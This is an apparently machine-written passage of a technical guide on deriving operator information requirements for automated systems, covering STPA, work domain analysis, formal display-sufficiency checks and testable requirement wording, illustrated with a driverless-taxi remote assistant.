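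Analysts can combine a scenario with interviews. In *Human-centered command and control*, Cook and Smallman interviewed experts about their present tasks and their expectations of future automation. The answers helped to build a model of current and future tasks, divide the tasks between people and machines, and identify what information the two would have to exchange. Cook and Smallman found that today's equipment does not meet the needs of the experts' present tasks, and experts can describe what it fails to give them. Their expectations of automation they have never used are less reliable, so the team should check those again once there is a prototype.

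### Cost and coverage

Interviews cost little compared with changing a message format after suppliers have built to it, but they take up the time of people who are hard to spare. If an analyst interviews 11 navigators for three hours each and spends another ten hours preparing and writing up each interview, the study takes 33 hours of the navigators' time and 143 of the analyst's. These illustrative figures exclude travel, time on the bridge and validation. Published studies can be smaller. For a goal-directed task analysis of conventional navigation, Sharma interviewed seven experienced navigators and involved three subject-matter experts.

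A scenario needs fewer experts at the start, but the analysts have to invent what the experts would otherwise have told them. Each decision ladder also takes extra work, so the analysts have to choose which decisions to draw one for. Massie and colleagues chose two of the several dozen decisions in their diagrams.

Interviews work best for situations the interviewees have met many times. A navigator can explain in detail what she needs to know in a crossing, and several navigators will soon start to repeat one another. This repetition is a reasonable sign that the list covers their present work, but no evidence that it covers a failure none of them has experienced.

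The test cases can have the same gap. Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations that varied the type of encounter, the amount of traffic, the presence of land and the other ship's ability to manoeuvre. To keep the planned experiment manageable, they left out weather, technical failures and grounding, and limited conflicts to one other ship at a time. They chose the five situations for reviewing the displays from this set, so the navigators had no occasion to say what they would need to know if, for example, a radar failed in a snowstorm.

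A task analysis can include some failures if the analyst looks for them. *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2019) extends an analysis of the future shore operators' tasks to the ways people could fail at them. Identifying the software's failures requires a different source of knowledge. Before the Tempe crash, a test driver could have described objects the car had handled badly, but only the engineers who wrote the software could have told an analyst that it discarded an object's previous positions with each new classification.

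## Deriving information needs from hazards and from the controlled process

Two other methods rely less on what operators can recall than goal-directed task analysis does. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the accidents they want to prevent and work back to what an operator would have to believe to cause one. In work domain analysis, they start with the process being controlled, such as the water and heat in a boiler, and list the quantities that determine whether it is working.

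### From an accident back to missing feedback

Leveson developed STPA at MIT, and engineers in several industries now use it. ISO 21448, a safety standard for cars, mentions it in an appendix as one suitable method, according to *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) divides the work into four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings.
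2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of all the controllers, including the operator, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up.
3. For each command, find the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. A command in such a context is an unsafe control action.
4. Work out why a controller would act that way.

The diagram alone can reveal an operator who has to give a command but gets no feedback to base it on. The third step is more systematic, because a command can be unsafe in only four ways. Leveson and Thomas apply these to pilots who can switch off the computer that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes:

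| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The crew leaves the computer on when the brakes behave abnormally |
| Giving the command | The crew switches it off when the brakes work normally and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function |
| Wrong time or order | The crew switches it off before automatic braking has finished |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because switching off is a single event; a crew could release a brake pedal too soon |

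Each entry describes the true state of the aircraft and leaves out what the crew believes. The analyst considers those beliefs in the fourth step, by looking for a process model that would make the unsafe action seem right. In 2012, for example, a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, therefore did not deploy. The pilots thought the reversers had deployed and applied high power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

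The unsafe control action was applying high power while the reversers were not deployed. The pilots' belief concerned one process-model variable, reverser position, so they needed feedback on the actual position before applying power.

Leveson and Thomas list four ways a process model can go wrong. The feedback may be incorrect, the controller may misinterpret or ignore it, it may arrive late or not at all, or the design may not provide it. If the design doesn't provide the feedback, a new information requirement is needed. Incorrect or late feedback may mean that an existing requirement doesn't specify the accuracy needed or the delay allowed. Misinterpretation is often a problem of presentation or training.

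Missing feedback can be hard to recognise as missing information. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Few people would have listed "nose dip" among a pilot's information needs. A remote assistant misses many such cues because she cannot feel the vehicle move.

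### Why an unsafe action can seem right

Basic STPA makes analysts look for the conditions behind an error, but France (2017) found that it offers little guidance on why people behave as they do. Her extension, Engineering for Humans, is meant to help engineers understand why an unsafe action may seem appropriate to the person taking it. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied the extension to how pilots control an aircraft's pitch when recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447.

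Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, give a simpler example from a collaboration between General Motors and MIT. A car is parking itself, its computer does not react to an obstacle, and the driver does not brake. They sort the possible wrong beliefs into three kinds:

| The belief concerns | What the driver wrongly believes |
|---|---|
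| The state of the system | The parking system is on, when it has switched itself off |
| The behaviour of the system | The system is reacting properly and will brake |
| The surroundings | There is no obstacle, or there is one but it is not in the car's path |

The analyst then works out how each belief could arise. If the system switched itself off, the driver may not have noticed or may not have understood what she noticed. Even a driver with a correct process model might not brake. She might not know that the brake pedal works during automated parking, might decide to switch the system off instead, or might still be waiting for it to act. A driver who is waiting needs to know how late the system normally brakes.

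Green and colleagues also distinguish a driver who believes there is no pedestrian from one who knows she cannot tell. The second may stop and check, so it helps to tell an operator what the system cannot detect.

The analysis covered four versions of the parking system, from one that only steers to one that also brakes, changes gear, accelerates and watches for obstacles. It identified 42, 41, 38 and 44 unsafe control actions by the driver, and 5, 13, 28 and 28 by the computer. Automating more of the task gave the computer more ways to go wrong and left the driver with about as many as before. The counts depend on how finely the analysts divided the actions, and they do not measure risk, but they are a good reason to keep the driver in the analysis as automation increases.

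*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) presents another extension, which considers separately whether information is available and whether the person detects it.

Analysts also have to decide where to put the person in the control structure. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) objects to how Engineering for Humans places the driver above the automation. That arrangement suits a factory supervisor, but a driver who shares control also acts on the vehicle directly, so she needs to know whether she or the automation is steering at any moment. A remote assistant who can only respond to a vehicle's requests does belong above the automation.

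### A remote assistant answers "path clear"

Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped in a narrow street. Its cameras detect a shape beside a builder's skip ten metres ahead, but its software cannot classify it. The shape could be a roll of carpet or a crouching person. The taxi asks for help, and the assistant can reply "path clear", in which case the taxi treats the shape as harmless and drives past it. The figures below are invented.

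The loss to prevent is death or injury. One hazard is that the taxi drives towards a person without enough room to stop. Another is that it stands in the way of an emergency vehicle. The unsafe versions of the command are:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The assistant does not send "path clear" when the path is clear and the taxi is blocking an ambulance | Blocked road |
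| Sent | She sends it when the shape is a person | Collision |
| Sent | She sends it when a cyclist is about to enter the path | Collision |
| Sent | She sends it to a different taxi, whose path is not clear | Collision |
| Wrong time | She sends it after someone has stepped into the path that was empty in her image | Collision |
| Wrong duration | Her permission remains in force when someone walks into the path later | Collision |

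The last row applies to "path clear", even though it is a single message, because the taxi stores the message as a permission. The taxi may have emergency brakes that would prevent some of these collisions, but Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list unsafe actions even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail.

To check the list for gaps, an analyst can use the context tables from Thomas (2013), *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. These tables divide the context into variables and list the combinations of their values. Three yes-or-no variables are enough for a first check: whether a person is in the path, whether one is about to enter it, and whether the taxi is blocking an ambulance. Of the eight combinations, sending "path clear" is hazardous in six, and not sending it is hazardous in four.

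In three combinations, both choices are hazardous because the taxi is blocking an ambulance and someone is in or near its path. Better information cannot make either choice safe, so the assistant needs another command, such as "reverse to the last junction", and that command needs its own analysis.

For the rows where she wrongly sends "path clear", the analyst next looks for beliefs that would make it seem right:

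| Belief | Process-model variable | Feedback that would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| "That is a roll of carpet" | Whether a person is in the path | A clear view of the shape, if possible from two angles |
| "The street looks like this now" | The age of the image | The time since the camera took it |
| "The taxi has ruled out a person and only wants me to confirm" | The taxi's own classification | The classification and its recent changes |
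| "The taxi will still brake if I am wrong" | How the taxi behaves after "path clear" | Which objects it will then ignore |

The age of the image limits what the assistant can know. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second covers 3 metres in 0.6 seconds, so if the image is that old, a cyclist who appears to be 3 metres from the path is already in it. If the assistant then takes 2 seconds to decide and her answer takes 0.4 seconds to reach the taxi, the total delay is 3 seconds, during which the cyclist covers 15 metres.

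The taxi then has to drive 10 metres to the skip, which takes √(2 × 10 ÷ 1) = 4.5 seconds if it accelerates from rest at 1 metre per second squared. It arrives 7.5 seconds after the camera took the image. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could have covered 11 metres, and the cyclist 37.

No assistant can promise that nobody within 37 metres will ride into the path, so the team should change the command's meaning from "path clear" to "the marked object is not a person". The taxi remains responsible for anyone who moves. The assistant's judgement about a stationary object stays valid much longer than a judgement that the path is clear.

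The operator needs to know the age of the image, because a shape in it might have been a person who has since moved. If the video link freezes on a quiet street, the picture looks normal. The system has to calculate the age from when the camera took the image. If it used the arrival time, a faulty link that kept resending the same frame would make that frame appear new. The clocks in the taxi and the office must also agree, since a half-second difference between them would make the stated age wrong by half a second.

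The team can now write these requirements:

- The system shall give the assistant a view of the marked object from every camera that can see it.
- The system shall inform the assistant of the age of each image, counted from the moment the camera took it, to within 0.1 seconds.
- The system shall inform the assistant within 0.2 seconds when the newest image is more than 0.6 seconds old.
- The system shall inform the assistant how the taxi classifies the marked object, and of every change in that classification since it detected the object.
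- The system shall inform the assistant of every person the taxi is tracking within 12 metres of its path.
- The system shall inform the assistant of any part of the path that no sensor can see.
- The system shall inform the assistant, before she answers, which objects the taxi will ignore after "path clear".
- The system shall inform the assistant which taxi will receive her answer.
- The taxi shall discard a "path clear" message that arrives more than 3.5 seconds after the camera took the image on which it is based.
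- The taxi shall cancel the permission when it detects a person in or about to enter its path.

The last two are functional requirements for the taxi. They deal with permissions that arrive late or last too long, which the assistant cannot reliably prevent however well informed she is. Another requirement must cover the ambulance, because she cannot know that the taxi is blocking an ambulance if every camera points forward.

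### How much depends on the analyst

Two analysts could produce different lists for the same taxi. One might think of a frozen image because she has worked with video links, while the other might not. Thomas wrote in 2013 that engineers had so far applied STPA ad hoc, without a rigorous procedure, and he developed context tables in response. The tables make it harder to overlook a combination of known variables, but the analyst still has to think of the variables, and filling in a table that omits the image's age won't reveal the frozen image.

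Leveson and Thomas write that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. The types cover the ways a command can be unsafe, but the analyst still has to find the contexts in which it is unsafe. They also point out that the analyst can make up for some mistakes later in the analysis. For example, an analyst who draws a command as feedback will not look for its unsafe versions, but will find the same problem later, when considering what happens if the feedback is missing or late.

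Harrington (2025) says in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that analysts with no training in human factors find the fourth step particularly difficult, and she wrote 113 prompts to help them. One describes a controller who is supposed to request updated information but does not realise that hers is outdated. In another, a controller thinks that two sources of information are independent when both rely on the same data. In the taxi example, the video and the classification may come from the same dirty camera, so their agreement would prove little. This suggests another requirement, to tell the assistant which sensors the classification relies on.

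Harrington tried the prompts on the US system for regulating medical tests that people use at home. An earlier study had found six scenarios for one unsafe control action, the regulator acting too late against a manufacturer whose tests give wrong results. She used the prompts to find 11 more. She acknowledges that this was not a rigorous validation. She knew the earlier results, and nobody compared analysts who used the prompts with similar analysts who did not. The prompts also create a lot of work, since applying all 113 to the six unsafe actions in the taxi example would mean considering 678 possible scenarios, many of them irrelevant or repetitive.

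Leveson and Thomas make stronger claims for STPA as a whole. They report that in every comparison with older methods, such as fault trees, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, analysts who had not been told about an accident found its cause only with STPA. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and a longer list of scenarios is not necessarily better.

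Hulme, Stanton and colleagues published a more independent test in 2021. They measured how consistently analysts applied STPA and two other systems-based methods when they repeated an analysis, and how well the results matched a reference. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them. Teams should therefore treat a single analyst's output as a draft. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, Leveson similarly expects expert reviewers, rather than automated tools or formal proofs, to find most safety-related errors in specifications.

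A more basic objection is that analysts cannot list scenarios for events they have not imagined. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that the growing complexity of systems that combine people and technology exposes a fundamental limitation of STPA, and proposes an extension. STPA does not require analysts to foresee every cause of an unsafe control action, since the action is unsafe whatever led to it, but the feedback they specify depends on the causes they thought of.

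### Starting from the process itself

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people find faults in complex equipment, took a different approach to unforeseen events, starting from the physical laws that govern the equipment. An analyst cannot list every possible fault in a boiler, but every boiler obeys the same laws. If operators can see whether a boiler is behaving as those laws predict for a working one, they can notice a fault that nobody foresaw.

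In work domain analysis, the analyst describes the process on several levels, usually five, from its purpose down to its physical form. Rasmussen called this the abstraction hierarchy. Kim Vicente, a Canadian engineer who worked with him, applied it to DURESS, a simulated plant in which two pumps supply water to two heated reservoirs:

| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Delivering the required amounts of water, at 40°C from one reservoir and 20°C from the other |
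| Abstract function | The laws and priorities it must respect | Conservation of mass and energy in each reservoir |
| Generalised function | The processes that achieve this | Moving, storing and heating water |
| Physical function | What the equipment can do and its current state | The settings of two pumps, eight valves and two heaters |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where each pipe and valve is |

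The level above any item in the hierarchy gives the reason for it, and the level below gives the means. A heater is there to add energy to the water, which keeps the water at 40°C. An operator can work down from the purpose to the equipment when the water is too cold, or up from a broken heater to see what it will affect.

Constraints link the levels. Suppose 6 kilograms of water flow into a reservoir every second at 10°C and flow out at 40°C. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the heater must supply 6 × 4.2 × 30 = 756 kilowatts. If the temperature is falling while the heater is set to 756 kilowatts and the flow is steady at 6 kilograms per second, the heater may have scaled up, or cold water may be getting in by another route. The operator can tell that energy is missing without an alarm for either fault.

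In the early 1990s, Vicente and Rasmussen turned this into a theory of display design called ecological interface design. "Ecological" refers to the operator's surroundings, here the process and its constraints. The display's graphics show these constraints directly. For instance, a line might connect the inflow and outflow of a reservoir, with its slope showing how fast the level should be rising or falling. The hierarchy provides the information requirements, and the rest of the theory covers how to present the information.

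### Quantities that no sensor measures

Analysts list the quantities in the hierarchy because the process depends on them, whether or not an instrument measures them. They can then check how the system would obtain each value. At Three Mile Island, an analyst who worked down from "remove heat from the core" would have come to the amount of water in the reactor vessel and found no direct measurement of it.

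The same check works for a taxi, whose clear distance must exceed its stopping distance. At 10 metres per second, it needs about 7 metres to stop on a dry road but 50 metres on ice that limits its braking to 1 metre per second squared. The taxi measures its speed accurately, but usually has to estimate tyre grip from how the tyres slip when it brakes or accelerates. An assistant who approves a path on a frosty morning may need to know that nobody has measured the grip.

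Designers often calculate a value that no sensor measures, which can hide a fault. Suppose 6 kilograms of water per second enter a reservoir and 4 leave through the outlet. The contents should grow by 2 kilograms per second, but a leak reduces this to 1. With sensors on the inflow, outflow and level, the operator can see that 1 kilogram per second is unaccounted for. Without an outflow sensor, the software might subtract the growth from the inflow and display an outflow of 5. The displayed values then balance, and the leak looks like higher demand.

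Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson studied this problem with a simulated pasteurising plant. They first used work domain analysis to determine which sensors the plant would need. In an experiment published in 2004, they compared a conventional display with an ecological one, each with either a minimal or a much fuller set of instruments. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the fuller set. With minimal instruments, the ecological display lost much of its benefit. The reliability of a graphic that shows a physical law therefore depends on the measurements behind it, so an information requirement for a calculated quantity should state which measurements the calculation uses.

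### Experiments with ecological displays

Most of the early evidence comes from DURESS. Researchers compared two displays of the same plant. One showed the equipment settings and the values the operator had to achieve. The other added information from the middle of the hierarchy, such as flows and mass and energy balances.

William Pawlak and Vicente reported in 1996 that the two displays led to similar performance when the plant worked normally. When something failed, people with the ecological display detected the fault faster and diagnosed it more accurately. The theory predicts this pattern, because the balances matter most when they no longer hold.

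Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente then studied six people who operated the plant almost every weekday for about six months. Even after months of practice, those with the conventional display occasionally took up to twice as long as usual on an ordinary task. But the ecological display did not help everyone. People gained a deep understanding of the plant only if they thought about what the display showed them. Those who merely followed its surface patterns could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly.

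With three people per display, one unusual participant can change the result. The displays also differed in both content and presentation, so the DURESS comparisons do not show how much of the benefit came from the extra information. The plant, with twelve components, was far simpler than a real one.

Catherine Burns and colleagues addressed the last objection in 2008 by testing licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. They compared traditional displays, newer displays designed around users' needs, and ecological displays. Operators using the ecological displays had markedly better situation awareness while monitoring the plant and detecting problems, but only in scenarios with no written procedure. The result supports the claim about unforeseen events more directly than any result from DURESS. It also suggests that ecological displays would help little in events that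 a plant's procedures already cover.

### Choosing a method

STPA suits systems in which people give a limited number of distinct commands and software does much of the rest. Analysts can begin with one controller, one command and one controlled process, before anyone has designed a display. STPA is the better choice for the taxi's assistant because the taxi's classification and its behaviour after "path clear" are design decisions that analysts could not derive from the laws of physics. Teams can reuse the results for testing, as *A system safety assurance framework* does by turning mistaken beliefs that drivers might hold into test scenarios.

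Work domain analysis suits plants, engines and power grids, where known laws connect the quantities that matter. It is much weaker in traffic, because conservation laws can't be used to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. The method does not specify who needs each piece of information or by when. An analyst who models only the physical process will also miss the automation's modes. For example, a ship's autopilot could be in the wrong mode while the forces on the hull balance.

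In a 2001 paper, Christopher Miller and Vicente compared the display requirements that the abstraction hierarchy produced for DURESS with those produced by hierarchical task analysis, which breaks an operator's work into goals and steps. The results overlapped, but each method produced requirements that the other did not. Task analysis was better at showing what an operator needs at each step of a procedure, while the hierarchy was better at showing the relationships an operator needs to know when no procedure fits.

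Greg Jamieson later tested the combination with professional operators in a petrochemical simulator. Operators whose ecological display also included information from a task analysis finished faster and used fewer control actions than operators with a conventional display. Neither study included STPA, so the case for combining STPA with work domain analysis is based on the two methods having different gaps.

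A team that can do only one full analysis can still add part of the other. For the taxi, it could use STPA and then spend an afternoon listing the physical quantities that determine whether each command is safe, such as tyre grip and stopping distance. For a chemical plant, it could use the abstraction hierarchy and then check the few commands that could cause a release against the four types of unsafe control action.

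## Checking with a formal model that the display says enough

Once designers have turned a list of information needs into a proposed display, a computer can check part of it by searching for situations that look the same to the operator but call for different actions. This works if the machine has a manageable number of states and the team knows what the operator should do in each.

### The sufficiency condition

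A state is a description of the machine at one moment, as detailed as the analysis needs. The display maps each state to what the operator sees, and several states may look the same. For each state, the team lists the acceptable actions. The display is sufficient at a given moment only if at least one action is acceptable in every state that looks like the current one.

Let *d*(*s*) be what the operator sees in state *s*, and *A*(*s*) the set of acceptable actions in that state. For every picture *x* that the display can show, the sets *A*(*s*) for all states with *d*(*s*) = *x* must have at least one action in common.

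The check has to cover the whole group of states, because comparing them in pairs can miss a problem. Suppose a driver can brake or steer left in one state, steer left or right in another, and brake or steer right in a third. Any two of these states share an action, but no action is acceptable in all three.

The valve lamp at Three Mile Island failed this condition, because it looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open.

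### A lane-keeping example

A hypothetical lane-keeping system steers a car on a motorway while the driver watches the road. One button switches the system on or off, and a lamp is lit when it is engaged.

| State | Acceptable action | Lamp | What the button does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged and healthy | Watch | On | Switches to standby |
| Engaged with a blinded camera | Take over | On | Disengages with a fault |
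| Standby | Steer | Off | Engages |
| Disengaged by a fault | Steer | Off | Nothing |

When the lamp is on, the driver cannot tell whether to watch or take over. The designers could make the lamp flash when the camera is blinded, but only if the software can detect this. If low sun hides the lane markings and the software keeps steering by a wrong estimate of the lane without detecting the problem, the lamp will not flash. The car then needs another sensor before any display can help.

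The designers could also require the driver to keep her hands on the wheel and steer along with the system at all times. She would then do the right thing in both engaged states, and the plain lamp would be enough. But she would lose most of the system's benefit, and the safety argument would depend on her doing this for hours.

When the lamp is off, the driver should steer in either state, so the two states can share a display until she tries to re-engage the system. She then needs to know which state the system is in, because the button works only from standby. If she presses it in the other state at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), lets go of the wheel and takes 2 seconds to notice that the lamp is still off, the car travels 60 metres with nobody steering.

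A sequence of actions therefore needs a second condition. If two states look alike, the same input must take both to states that also look alike. Otherwise the operator finds out what her input does only after she makes it. Without using mathematics, *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) similarly advises that a display should show the current mode and the conditions under which the system will change to another. In this example, showing "ready" in standby and "unavailable" after a fault would be enough.

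### Checking an interface against the machine

A driver also relies on what the manual taught her about the button. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, include this knowledge in their procedure, which uses four descriptions:

- the machine model, with all its states and the events that move it from one to another
- the task specification, which sorts the states into classes that the user must be able to tell apart
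- the interface, which determines the events the user can observe
- the user model, which is the simplified picture of the machine that she gets from the manual, training and display

The interface may give an event its own signal, give several events the same signal, or hide an event. A program runs the machine model and the user model side by side through every possible sequence of events and looks for two kinds of failure. In an error state, the user model indicates a different class from the one the machine is in. In a blocking state, the machine can produce an event that the interface shows but the user model does not allow for, such as a chime that is not in the manual.

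Heymann and Degani illustrate this with a vehicle transmission that has three gears (low, medium and high). The driver changes gear by pushing a lever up or down. Within each gear, the transmission shifts automatically between torque levels, which gives eight states: three in low, two in medium and three in high. The driver has to know which gear she is in and which one she is about to enter, but not the torque level.

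A display that shows only the three gears is not sufficient. Pushing the lever up from the first two torque levels of low gear leads to medium, but pushing it up from the third leads to high. If the manual describes only the change to medium, a driver who pushes the lever up from the third level will think she is in medium gear when she is in high. A manual that describes both changes is correct, but she still cannot predict which gear she will get.

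Heymann and Degani also consider an interface that splits low gear into LOW-1, from which the lever should shift to medium, and LOW-2, from which it should shift to high. The display has to show which of the two applies. If it just clicked at every automatic up-shift, the driver would have to count clicks, because the lever's effect changes only at the second up-shift, from the second level to the third.

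### Generating the smallest adequate display

The same descriptions can be used to generate an interface. Heymann and Degani start with the full machine model and merge states for as long as the user can still do her task. In outline, the merging works like this:

1. Mark every pair of states that belong to different classes.
2. Mark any other pair from which the same event leads to a pair that already has a mark.
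3. Repeat step 2 until no new pair gets a mark.
4. Merge the states into as few groups as possible, without putting a marked pair in the same group. The same event must always lead from one group into a single group.

The lane-keeping system has six pairs of states. If the classes are "watch", "take over" and "steer", step 1 marks all of them except standby and fault. Pressing the button in standby leads to the healthy engaged state, but pressing it after a fault changes nothing. The healthy engaged state and fault are already a marked pair, so step 2 marks standby and fault as well. No states can merge, and the driver needs four different displays.

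The number of displays needed depends on how the team defines the driver's actions. If "take over" and "steer" count as the same action, the blinded-camera and fault states can share a display, because the driver should steer in both and pressing the button in either state leads to the fault state. Three displays are then enough: "steering", "ready" and "unavailable, steer yourself". This calculation considers only the button, so automatic changes that the driver has to predict could mean that the two states need separate displays again.

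A smaller display leaves the operator less to search through, but the smallest one is not always the safest. The procedure that generates a minimal display removes whatever she doesn't need in the states the team has modelled, which can include the mass and energy balances that work domain analysis keeps for unforeseen faults. The team should use the minimal display to identify what must stay, and should not delete other information just because the procedure left it out.

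The user model describes what a person has learned, which may differ from what she does. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) therefore models the user's task behaviour separately in its analysis of a programmable device, alongside models of her mission, the interface, the automation and the surroundings. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) reviews the wider field, in which analysts use mathematical proof to search for combinations of conditions and human actions that could lead to failure.

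### What the operator remembers and infers

If the driver in the lane-keeping example remembers hearing a fault chime a minute ago, she knows that the button won't work, even though the lamp looks the same as in standby. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) describes the operator by a local state, which contains all the information available to her at a given moment. The analyst decides what goes into this state, so it can include a remembered chime as well as the present display. An analyst who includes the chime should also ask what happens if someone who didn't hear it drives the car next.

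Moses and Shamo start from the standard definition of knowledge, under which an operator knows a fact if it is true in every situation she cannot distinguish from the present one. This definition assumes unlimited reasoning, so by that standard a chess player would know the result of the game after the first move.

They therefore add a more modest kind of knowledge with three layers. The first layer is the facts the operator reads from the interface. The second is the conclusions she draws automatically, such as which of two numbers is larger. The third is the conclusions she draws from rules she learned in training, but she can apply these rules only once and cannot use one conclusion to reach another.

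This limit matters for the taxi's assistant in the earlier example. Working out whether she can see far enough down the oncoming lane takes several steps, each using the result of the last. Even if all the numbers were on her screen, in this model she would not know the answer, so the system would have to do the calculation for her.

Moses and Shamo require the operator's knowledge to be sound, so that everything she thinks she knows is true, and adequate, so that she can always recognise an unacceptable state. A broken brake-fluid warning lamp makes a driver's knowledge unsound, because she concludes that there is enough fluid when there is not. A cockpit with a single "wheels up" lamp gives the pilot sound but inadequate knowledge, because the lamp is off both while the wheels are still moving and once they have locked in place, and the pilot may land only in the second case.

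They also prove that if the operator's limited knowledge is sound, she would know the same facts by the stricter standard definition. Therefore, if a perfect reasoner could not recognise a dangerous state from the available information, no training can enable a real operator to do so reliably, and the design has to change.

Moses and Shamo apply this to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data, then edited it so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen displayed the new values, but the machine treated the patient with the old ones.

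The proof compares two histories, one in which the machine processes the edited data before treatment and one in which it does not. The operator's local state during treatment is the same in both, so she cannot recognise the dangerous one. Moses and Shamo propose that the machine indicate readiness only after processing the latest data, and they prove that this makes the operator's knowledge adequate in their model. In the real machine, however, the software had missed the edit, so a new indicator would not have helped unless the software also registered every edit.

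The Therac-25's faults were well known before this analysis, and Moses and Shamo acknowledge that the case is unusually simple. The proof convincingly explains why the display failed, but it is weak evidence that designers would find such a flaw in a new machine.

### Quantities instead of states

Many displays show continuous quantities, such as speed or voltage, that do not divide naturally into a short list of states. In *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest set of displayed quantities from which a user can work out and predict what matters for her task.

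In the simplest example, a robot moves along a line and must stay above a minimum speed. The display could show its position, speed, acceleration or camera direction. Position alone is enough, because the user can judge the speed from how quickly the position changes. If the display showed only acceleration, the user would also need to know the robot's starting speed.

The number of possible combinations grows from 15 for four quantities to more than a billion for 30. Vinod and colleagues found ways to avoid trying every combination and applied them to a standard test model of a power grid with 118 connection points.

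The method assumes that users can work out rates of change from what they see, which is plausible for a moving needle but much less so for changing digits. It also requires the display to give more information to users who trust the automation less. This could leave complacent operators with the least information, although they may most need reminding that the automation can fail.

### Limits of the calculation

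The number of states grows fast. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts produce 1,048,576 combinations. If one assistant supervises ten taxis and each can be in eight states, the taxis together have more than a billion possible states. Analysts can leave out details to keep the model small, but they have to be sure no omitted detail changes what the operator should do.

The team must also know the acceptable actions before the check, so the table of decisions and the hazard analysis have to come first. Heymann and Degani treat the machine model and the task specification as "given and beyond dispute". Any mistake in the table or the analysis therefore carries over into the proof. If the team wrongly decides that a driver may keep watching after the camera is blinded, the on/off lamp will pass the check.

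Learned components are harder to check, because a neural network that steers from camera images has no short list of states. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) reports a different approach, tried on two small steering networks in a simulator. A program took a clear image and a degraded one, such as a foggy one, from the same camera position and calculated limits on the steering error for every blend of the two. The program correctly predicted every outcome on the simulated highway, but the paper claims success only for a narrow aspect of verification. Such a result might help determine how much fog should move a lane-keeping system from "watch" to "take over". It would not show that the car can measure the fog, or that the driver can tell which state she is in.

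People are no easier to model. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, ask instead what the automation needs to know about the person. They used a simulation of human thinking to derive a small model of a driver, then calculated whether the automation could keep the car safe whatever that model driver did. They tried this on one simplified driving scenario. They describe the driver model as coarse and did not apply their planned procedure for refining it. Any guarantee from such a calculation covers only the model driver, and real drivers may do things the model leaves out.

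The team doesn't need to test a display with operators if it fails the sufficiency check, because operators can't distinguish two states that look identical, however closely they watch. Operators may still not read a display that passes, so the team also needs simulator tests.

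## Writing the requirement so that it can be built and tested

Once a team knows which facts a display must show, it has to word them so that a supplier can build to them and a tester can tell when they are missing. A topic such as "how soon the next car will arrive" needs numbers, conditions and a reason before it becomes a requirement. These usually lead to further requirements for equipment that the operator never sees.

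### From "adequate awareness" to a testable statement

Suppose the specification for the driverless taxi includes the requirement "The system shall provide the assistant with adequate awareness of traffic." The taxi company and its supplier can both sign it while expecting different things, and no test could settle which of them is right.

A first rewrite adds the decision the assistant must make: "When a taxi requests approval of a path through the oncoming lane, the system shall give the remote assistant adequate awareness of oncoming traffic." This rules out a lot of data, such as the traffic behind the taxi, but nobody can measure "adequate awareness". Awareness is also a state of mind, which a supplier cannot deliver.

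The second rewrite replaces it with a fact. The assistant has to judge whether the lane will stay clear long enough, so she needs a time: "The system shall inform the remote assistant how many seconds remain until the nearest oncoming vehicle reaches the stretch of lane that the taxi would use." A tester could now check that the system gives a time, but a reading that was ten seconds old or five seconds wrong would pass.

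The third rewrite adds the figures "to within 0.5 seconds, from measurements no more than 0.5 seconds old". They come from the example of the taxi behind the van, in which the taxi returns to its own lane 11 seconds after the measurement. The taxi can see 190 metres ahead and uses the first 30, so an oncoming car at the edge of its view is 160 metres from that stretch. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers this distance in 11.5 seconds, which leaves half a second for error. If the reading could be wrong by 2 seconds, the assistant would have to require 13 seconds, and the taxi would have to see 211 metres ahead.

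One more gap remains, because an empty lane and a dead radar both produce no reading. The team therefore adds separate statements for the two cases. The complete record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Remote assistant |
| Decision served | Whether to approve a path through the oncoming lane |
| Content | Seconds until the nearest oncoming vehicle reaches the stretch of lane that the taxi would use |
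| Accuracy | Within 0.5 seconds |
| Maximum age | 0.5 seconds |
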